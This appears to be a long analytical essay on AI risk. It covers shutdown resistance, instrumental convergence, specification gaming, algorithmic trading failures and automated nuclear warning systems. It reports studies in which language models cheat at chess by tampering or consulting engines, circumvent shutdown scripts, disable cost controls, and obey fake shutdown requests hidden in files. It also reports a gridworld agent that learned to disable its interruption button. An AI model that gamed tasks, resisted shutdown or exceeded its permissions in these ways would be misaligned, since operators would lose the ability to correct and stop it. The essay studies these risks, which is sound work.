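Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejects premise 4. He objects to categorical statements about what general AI systems "will" do when nobody has built one. He thinks these predictions apply only to systems that have explicitly stated goals, calculate how to maximise them, and treat their conclusions as beyond question. A mind could instead satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that no single goal overrides everything else. Loosemore says human minds work this way, and that no human-level system of the goal-maximising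 type exists.

His complaint about the word "will" is fair. Omohundro's argument holds for a pure maximiser, but it is much harder to show that every powerful system will become one.

Loosemore also argues that the dangerous design contradicts itself. A system intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, so it couldn't ignore engineers who told it that it had made a mistake. This argument is less convincing, because a robot can be quite unsure of its reasoning and still prefer 89.1 expected wins to 85.5. The engineers' protest would change its choice only if its objective gave some weight to what they had meant. Most of the seven billion people Loosemore uses as examples would also object to being switched off.

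The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on the claim in premise 1 that nothing else counts. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that a system may have many goals, and that staying on could help with one while hindering another, such as respecting what people want. Nobody can tell whether such a system would resist shutdown without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has.

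Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that formalizes the argument. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what would happen if nobody pressed its shutdown button will reliably prevent people from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. The penalty in the table violates that condition. Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to give the agent a preference that depends on what people ask for. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat whatever it has just found on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to.

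He also argues that a case for existential risk needs systems that resist shutdown even when their actions are about to cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals a system might have. Omohundro's robot, for example, is supposed to win against good players, so it might have reason to keep a few of them alive. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the leading informal defence of instrumental convergence nor the mathematical theorems establish a version strong enough to support the case for existential risk.

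### Learning from interruptions

The robot in Premise 2 can predict what being off would mean, but a learning system can acquire the same bias against being turned off without making that prediction.

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. It can learn this without knowing what a shutdown is, because the interruptions lower the average reward for going outside.

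Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After each step, both revise their estimate using the reward *r* that they have just received plus the estimated value of what comes next, which they discount by a factor γ:

- Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).
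- Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

If a person interrupts the robot by overriding its action, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate, so it starts to rate situations in which people interrupt lower. Q-learning ignores the forced action because it uses only the best available action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, provided that the robot can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action. Sarsa does not, but it will if it is modified slightly to use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

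They prove a similar result for an idealised agent too powerful for any real computer to run, and offer it as a counterexample to Omohundro's claim that very capable systems would resist shutdown. Applied to the chess robot, their method would make it count its expected wins as if nobody were going to unplug it, so disabling the switch would only lose it a game. They leave open whether this works for all learning methods, including those that adjust a system's behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action.

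*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in a tiny simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. On the way, it has to cross a square that has a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ends, which can take 100 steps. It can disable this interruption by taking a slightly longer route over a button.

The experiment used two learning algorithms that were current at the time. A2C, which learns from its actual behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is closer to Q-learning, did not. That result required a small change to the code so that Rainbow learned from the action it was forced to take, not the one it had proposed.

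These are old algorithms in a simple simulated world, but they provide part of the answer. The agent in the warehouse could only move in four directions, which makes it simpler than any chess program, and A2C still learned to disable its off switch. It learned this mostly because the designers had put the button that disabled the switch within reach and set up the task so that pressing it led to more reward, rather than because it was intelligent.

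### General models told to win at chess

Recent language models can take far more actions than a chess program can. In a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, models told to win at chess sometimes tampered with the game instead of just playing it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites the study as a well-publicised example of models exploiting the wording of a task, but notes that it used a single toy setting. Every leading model tested in the 2026 paper did something similar at least some of the time in most of the paper's eight settings, none of which involved chess.

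Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, return to board games with newer models. They told each model to win a game of chess or Go from a favourable position, and left a clue showing how to reach a game-playing engine. Asking the engine for help counted as cheating, so these rates cover more than tampering:

| Model | Games with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
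| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

A model that doesn't cheat at one task can still cheat at others. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but always cheated in several other categories. How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the software around it. Muse Spark's cheating rate at board games rose from 50% to 94% when the researchers replaced its maker's software with a general-purpose alternative.

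The wording of the task also affects how often models cheat. An earlier version of the chess test, by Dean Valentine, told models to beat the best current chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to demonstrate their chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. An instruction to "beat the best algorithms" may reasonably imply that using a computer is allowed.

The models' cheating also seems to vary roughly as the worked example would predict. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes tests of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro at chess and tic-tac-toe. The models cheated less when they had a workable alternative, and more as that alternative became more expensive.

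These results fit Broersen's concession much better than they fit any fear about chess programs. The models in these tests were narrow only in the sense that they had been given one task, and they could still explore files and run commands. Stockfish plays chess much better than most of them but can't do either of those things, so it needs no instructions about fair play.

### General models told to stop

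Researchers have tested whether models resist shutdown separately from whether they cheat at chess. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time.

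The models had instructions to finish the problems and no clear instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added one, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2%. A Google DeepMind team then eliminated the resistance in three leading models just by explaining that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems. Much of the resistance probably came from confusion about which instruction took priority.

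Tests with clearer rules find lower rates. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on ordinary office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling the cost controls that were about to end a training run. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. *SysAdmin* (2026), which put models in charge of a simulated computer system, estimates power-seeking rates of 0% to about 5%, depending on the model.

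*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding and command-line sessions and had seven models respond, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. The rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was at or near zero in all three sets.

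Some of the models' explanations resemble Omohundro's argument. Between 12% and 26% of the failures, depending on the setting, included a statement that the task came first. After a warning that it was running out of budget and had to stop, Kimi K3 decided to finish the job quickly. But many failures had no explanation, and on the command-line tasks the most common reason given was that the request looked suspicious.

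A model is sometimes right to be suspicious of a shutdown request. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had usually obeyed genuine requests even without the check, stopped for 26. If a model stops for anyone who asks, an attacker can switch it off as easily as its operator can.

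## How a system that never leaves its task can still do damage

A machine that doesn't try to stay switched on can still do a lot of harm before anyone switches it off. Its objective may be misspecified, meaning it differs from what the designers wanted, or the machine may act too quickly for people to step in. Both worries are much older than Omohundro's chess robot, and they also started with a board game.

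### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers programs

MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacks the belief that only what somebody has put into a machine can come out of it.

Wiener's main evidence is a group of checkers programs from IBM. The simplest kind of game program scores every legal move using weighted factors, such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights fit the wins best, and uses those from then on. He reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy in endgames because it used the same strategy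 throughout. The programmer had chosen only the factors, not the final weights, so he could no longer predict how it would play.

Wiener accepts that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but he worries that they may understand it too late to prevent the damage. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) treats the article as the start of a new view of machines, in which their speed could keep people from knowing when to turn them off.

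Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that counts as a victory under those rules but destroys the country.

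In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener defines learning as adjusting a system so that it does better by some criterion of merit. The rules of a game such as checkers supply that criterion, which is winning. For a factory or a war, somebody has to write the criterion down and may get it wrong.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* excerpts his reply. Samuel says that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

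The two men disagree about whether a machine can have anything of its own, but they disagree much less about what it might do. "Subsidiary intentions" is a large concession, because the weights in a learning checkers program are subsidiary in exactly this sense, and the program could still beat the man who wrote the rules. A program's behavior can follow strictly from its instructions and still surprise the person who wrote them.

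Wiener's warning holds if people sometimes give a machine the wrong instructions and sometimes find out too late, even if the machine has no will. If anything, Samuel's obedient machine would be more dangerous in charge of the bottle factory than a machine with some judgement of its own, which might have questioned the need for so many bottles.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still calls Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and almost paranoid, given how much good computers had done. That was a reasonable judgment of the computers of the time, but a good record in offices and laboratories can't show how a machine would behave after training on a war game with a flawed scoring system. Samuel also quotes an earlier paper in which Wiener denied that machines posed the danger of an independent will. The danger Wiener saw then was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities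 and shortcomings", which Samuel could have accepted without changing his position on will.

### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example of a misspecified objective. The company trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced.

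The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players did.

DeepMind (2020) explains the error as a case of reward shaping, which means giving a learning system small rewards along the way because the final result alone teaches it too slowly. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best unless the extra rewards are "potential-based". In the simplest version, designers choose a measure of progress Φ, such as metres travelled along the course, and for each step pay out

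Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

If a boat earns 50 points for gaining 50 metres and loses them when it drifts back, going round in a circle earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners kept reappearing, and the boat never lost the points it earned from them.

That repair works only if somebody has noticed the problem and can measure progress. OpenAI suggests more general repairs, such as having the program imitate human players or having people rate its performances, and thinks a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough here. It also suggests inferring a sensible objective from many similar games, but warns that this could go wrong too. A program trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might apply the same small penalty everywhere.

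The boat program only ever steered a boat. It stayed within its task even more strictly than the Tetris program that paused the game forever, which used a button that isn't part of play. Only a video game was at stake, and anyone watching could see within a minute that something was wrong. Wiener's factory owner had plenty of time to notice a problem but didn't look, while people in the stock market have seen a problem as it happened and had too little time to respond.

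### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The main share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day when they suddenly dropped another 5% to 6%, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The commission, which regulates the US stock market, investigated the crash together with the futures market regulator.

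Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account at length and add an analysis of their own. The trouble started with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In Eastern time, the main events were these:

1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it already held. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time it took.
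2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, absorbed some of the selling at first, as did other buyers. In the next 13 minutes, the program sold about 35,000 contracts.
3. Buyers disappeared. There had been offers to buy about 100,000 contracts that morning. By 2:40 there were 15,000, and by 2:45 about 1,000.
4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and withdraw orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
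5. Many individual shares went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
6. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back where it had been before the plunge, and most shares had recovered too.

Like the boat's points, the trading volume used in the 9% rule was an imperfect proxy. Volume usually gives a rough idea of how much a market can absorb, but here it stopped reflecting real demand. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report on the worst moment, when high-frequency traders passed the same contracts round like a "hot potato". In about 15 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Under the 9% rule, the program's target for the next minute is 2,700 contracts whether traders have just passed 30,000 back and forth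 or new investors have bought 30,000.

It is less clear how much of the crash the program caused. It sold more than half its contracts after the pause, while the price was rising, so its sales can't simply have pushed the price down. Berman (2010), who worked on the investigation at the SEC, says in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved over several minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a market data company, argues that the seller never placed orders for immediate sale at the going price, but they also cite a later study that found about half of the program's orders were of that kind.

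The evidence doesn't show that the high-frequency traders were to blame either. Kirilenko and colleagues find that they traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Together, they and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they were not going to absorb 75,000. Berman concludes that they didn't directly cause the selling, but that they didn't steady the market either and followed prices down.

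The second half of the crash came largely from precautions. Many firms had limits on their losses, their holdings and the price moves they would tolerate, and they pulled back when prices passed these limits. Their staff told investigators they couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a fault in the data. Stopping was sensible for any one firm, but the firms that stopped were the ones that normally did the buying. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman finds it telling that buyers across the entire market couldn't come up with $25 million for the company's shares at 23% off, when the price rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes.

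The full report on the crash came out at the end of September, nearly five months after an event that had lasted less than an hour. A preliminary report, published twelve days after the crash, contained facts but no real explanation. A dedicated SEC team then spent three months assembling and analysing the stock market data, mostly minute by minute, because nobody could reliably reconstruct trading to the millisecond. Wiener had predicted delays of this kind, and Berman himself asks whether trading has become so fast and complex that only the most sophisticated firms can keep track of what they are doing.

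### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a much more ordinary mistake nearly put Knight Capital out of business. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure back almost a decade.

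In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code in place. A counter in that code stopped it from sending more orders once the original order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old on-off setting. A technician installed it on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

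On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling.

The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Senior staff saw strange positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the router. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then started running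 Power Peg too.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for every minute of trading. If the loss built up fairly evenly, disconnecting the router after two minutes would have kept it to about $20 million. Wiener feared that people would not know when to turn a machine off because they could not follow what it was doing. Knight's case partly answers him, because its staff didn't understand what was wrong with the router but had seen enough to justify disconnecting it. The SEC faults the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to do so. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

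Samuel's description of machines fits Knight. The eighth server ran only what Knight's own programmers had put into it, but they had done so many years earlier and had forgotten what the code did.

The programs in both episodes were simple. Nothing in the official accounts indicates that the 9% rule or Power Peg learned anything, and many people wouldn't call either of them AI, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often learning systems fail. They show that a program needs little intelligence to cause a very large loss if it can act quickly and without anyone's approval.

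### Prices that stay high

A program that learns can do harm in a less obvious way, by being good at what its owner wants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, the method that Orseau and Armstrong found could ignore interruptions. They consistently learned to charge more than they would under normal competition, without communicating with one another. If one program cut its price, the others punished it with temporary price cuts of their own, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the researchers changed the number of sellers, made their costs or demand unequal, or added various kinds of uncertainty.

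Punishment works by making undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 for one week, but then a price war reduces both sellers' earnings to 4 a week. The seller that undercut gains 5 once and loses 6 for every week of the war, so even a one-week war leaves that seller worse off. A program that keeps trying out prices can learn this from its profits alone, with no concept of a rival or an agreement.

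This is only a simulation, and economists have disagreed about how to interpret such results. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. They say that the two sets of programs differ in whether they try new prices at random or mechanically, and that programs that try prices at random do learn genuine collusion. In an article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess. They add that regulators shouldn't dismiss it lightly, because pricing programs are already widely used.

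If it does happen in real markets, it will be harder to catch than a crash, because customers pay only a little more each week and the companies involved have no reason to complain. A trading firm that replaced a fixed rule like the 9% rule with a program that learns could end up with both problems, because the program could adopt a strategy that nobody chose and carry it out faster than anyone can follow.

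### What limited the losses

The harm from the flash crash and the Knight failure was financial, and much of the money moved from one trader to another. The SEC notes that Knight's orders gave some people worse prices and others better ones. Knight's $460 million loss is therefore not a measure of the loss to the economy.

The five-second pause on May 6 also shows that people can build a brake as fast as the machine, so they don't always have to match its speed themselves. They still have to decide in advance what should trigger the brake. On the E-mini, the trigger was a cascade of orders that would have moved the price by more than six index points. Wiener's advice to be sure that a machine's purpose is what people really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it" applies to brakes too. The firms' own limits were also brakes, and they helped push share prices down.

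Berman blamed the lack of coordination. In a stadium, he said, everyone can see the field if they all sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand. In the months after the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that pauses all trading in a stock when its price moves 10% or more within five minutes. It paused trading in about a dozen stocks in the first few months. Berman considered the trial a success, but warned that limits on price moves treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause.

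A pause helps only where stopping is safe. If an exchange halts trading for five seconds, hardly anyone is worse off, and buyers who know roughly what a company is worth have a chance to come back. A program flying an aircraft can't stop for five seconds while people think. Even a sensible stop can leave someone worse off, as in the small example of the Waymo that braked and then stayed on a teenager's foot.

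The damage was also limited because Knight's router handled only about 1% of trading in US-listed shares. Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake, so it had a strong reason to fix the problem. The owners of pricing programs lack that incentive because they profit from the harm.

After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m., according to the SEC. They could do this because a trade is an entry in a record, which they can delete later. A hospital can't undo a dose that an automatic pump has already given a patient, and nobody could undo an automated nuclear response once the missiles had landed.

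## Narrow systems in charge of weapons and warning systems

A system's authority is its power to cause real-world effects without a person's approval, and it has little to do with the system's intelligence. A simple program that scans satellite images for the heat of a rocket could alert an officer, start the engines of a bomber fleet or launch missiles, depending on what engineers connect it to. The program would make the same mistakes in all three cases, but the consequences would be worst if it could launch missiles, because a launch cannot be undone.

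### Bundy's argument and his exception

Bundy thinks the danger comes from AI that is too dumb rather than too smart. He borrows Sloman's idea that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine can be superb at one thing and useless at everything else. People forget this when a program beats every human at Go. A human champion would probably be bright in other ways, so they expect the same of the program and trust it with work it can't do. A diagnosis program might then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't recognise, which would harm the patient but not humanity. Bundy wants designers to give each system a model of its own limits, so it can warn users when a case falls outside them.

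In a letter published in Communications of the ACM, a reader objected that Bundy's four examples (Deep Blue, a self-driving car, a quiz program and AlphaGo) gave too limited a picture of AI. Later developments support that objection, since the leading AI systems are now much more general than any of those four. But Bundy's claim about narrow machines doesn't depend on how general other systems become.

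Bundy himself accepts that a dumb machine could threaten humanity in one case, if people were stupid enough to let it launch weapons of mass destruction on its own. He thinks they came close with the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", which he attributes to President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller. Under the 1983 proposal, satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and X-ray lasers would destroy the missiles from space before they reached orbit. The system would have only seconds to act, so no person could check the warning first.

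Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that the system would most likely raise a false alarm and start the war it was supposed to prevent. He and some Edinburgh colleagues met British defence scientists working on the project, who admitted that they agreed. The project later became more modest.

This is a participant's account, and nobody built the system, so there is no record of how often it would have fired by mistake. The lasers were also meant to hit missiles, not cities, so whether a false alarm would have led to war depends on how Soviet commanders would have reacted to weapons going off in space. Still, Bundy's scenario requires only that a machine misread a sensor, which is a simpler failure than the one Wiener warned about, in which a machine trained on war games chooses a bad strategy.

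### What a one-in-a-million error rate means

Suppose a warning system checks for missiles once a minute, and one check in a million gives a false alarm. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance of a whole year without a false alarm is

0.999999^525,600 ≈ 0.59

That leaves about a 41% chance of at least one. If the system could launch missiles by itself, that would be its chance of launching them by mistake each year.

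If a person reviews each alarm before any launch and correctly rejects 99% of the false ones, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch falls to about 0.5%. That is a large improvement, but nuclear weapons stay in service for a long time, and over 50 years the chance of at least one mistaken launch is still about 23%.

| False alarms that people reject | Chance of a mistaken launch in one year | Chance over 50 years |
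|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | Almost certain |
| 50% | 23% | Almost certain |
| 90% | 5.1% | 93% |
| 99% | 0.52% | 23% |
| 99.99% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

Two people who each reject 99% of false alarms would together reject 99.99%, but only if their mistakes are independent. If both look at the same faulty screen, the second person adds much less.

The 99% rejection rate for false alarms also depends on how much time people have. *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (Podvig, 2006) discusses launch-on-warning, the policy of being ready to fire back before the enemy's missiles land. Because there is so little time, commanders need procedures that favour a quick response, and they can rely only on the warning system's data. If haste lowered the rejection rate to 90%, the yearly risk would be ten times as high.

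Trusting the machine too much has a similar effect. An officer who approves everything the screen shows has in practice handed over the authority, whatever the rules say. Officers may be tempted to do this because the system is right 999,999 times out of a million. But if the chance of a real attack in any given year is one in a thousand, the system would produce about 526 false alarms for every real one, so an alarm with no other evidence to support it would be false about 99.8% of the time. An officer who has learned from experience that most alarms are false may make the opposite mistake and ignore a real attack.

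### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, collected data from satellites and radars. It sent warnings to three other command posts, including that of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers. Two senators investigated after a series of false alarms.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers hold the first, more senior commanders join the second, and the president joins the third. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held thousands of routine first-level conferences and another 147, roughly one every four days, about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached the second level, but no alarm had ever reached the third.

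As a rough comparison, people with a 99% chance of rejecting each false alarm would have only a 23% chance of rejecting all 147. The real safeguards were probably more reliable, partly because they had several stages and more than one kind of sensor.

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to run a nuclear war, though he was not on board. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes press reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape as a distortion.

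According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the radars showed no attack, and tensions were low enough for people to doubt the warning from the start. Even so, missile crews were on their highest alert and bomber crews had boarded their planes before the alarm ended. The organization says it ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

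A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200. Its staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their planes and start the engines. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, reports that twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards, it showed 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly all landed. Pacific Command sent up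 its airborne command post. The second-level conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would follow, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

NORAD then changed its software to catch a repeat. On June 6, while its engineers were running the same equipment to find the fault, the false missile warnings reappeared, the new software didn't catch them, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He wanted to strengthen the human safeguards and make sure that repeated false alarms didn't lead anyone to ignore a real one.

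According to the Senate report, until that June the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. The officer gave the order but had little to decide, so in practice a broken chip could cause the bomber force to start its engines, though not to launch anything. The new instructions required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first.

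Official accounts disagree about how dangerous the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because trained people checked the data at every step and an attack would have required many more decisions after the engines were started. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concludes in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". In later testimony, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

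The senators have the better evidence that no American was about to launch. But the GAO's concern about a crisis includes what other countries might have done. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive recounts that journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with an alert of their own. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

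### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite reported an American missile launch from Montana, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow where staff checked such warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Its designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

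Petrov judged the alarm false. He had learned that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. Ground radars also showed nothing, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). His regular job was improving the software of the warning system, which had gone into service before it was fully ready. An officer who knew the system only from a manual might have trusted it more.

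His reasoning would have failed against the alarm of November 1979, because that software simulated exactly the kind of massive attack he had learned to expect. Officers then had to check the satellites and radars to learn that the attack wasn't real. The Soviet Union seems to have also concluded that it needed independent checks. In 1984, it apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections.

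Petrov, who is often called the man who saved the world, had the job of confirming or rejecting the warning, and didn't have the power to launch missiles. Russia Matters reports that the system had already sent the warning to the General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues say only that this is possible, and that the arrangements for authorising a launch at the time are unclear. If he had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would have had a few minutes to decide what to do, and nobody can know what they would have decided.

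### Why armed forces want automation

Brown (1980) makes the case for speed in *False Missile Alerts*, another memo to Carter. Missiles arrive too quickly for people to collect and compare data from many sensors by hand, so a warning system has to be partly automatic. Long-range missiles took about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines could take less. The 1980 alarms partly support him, because automatic sensors also gave officers the evidence that there was no attack. A slower system might have left them with no data to check the warning against.

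Podvig notes another advantage of launch-on-warning. A country that can launch even its most vulnerable missiles before an attack destroys them has less reason to fire first in a crisis. The policy can therefore reduce the risk of deliberate war, even though it raises the risk of accidents.

Armies have two other reasons to automate weapons on the battlefield. A drone that can finish an attack by itself still works after jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot, and crewless vehicles let an army attack a defended position without sending its own soldiers there. Automatic guns that shoot down incoming shells or missiles are even easier to justify, since a person may have no time to approve each shot and the guns aren't aiming at people. They can still hit a friendly aircraft by mistake.

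### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

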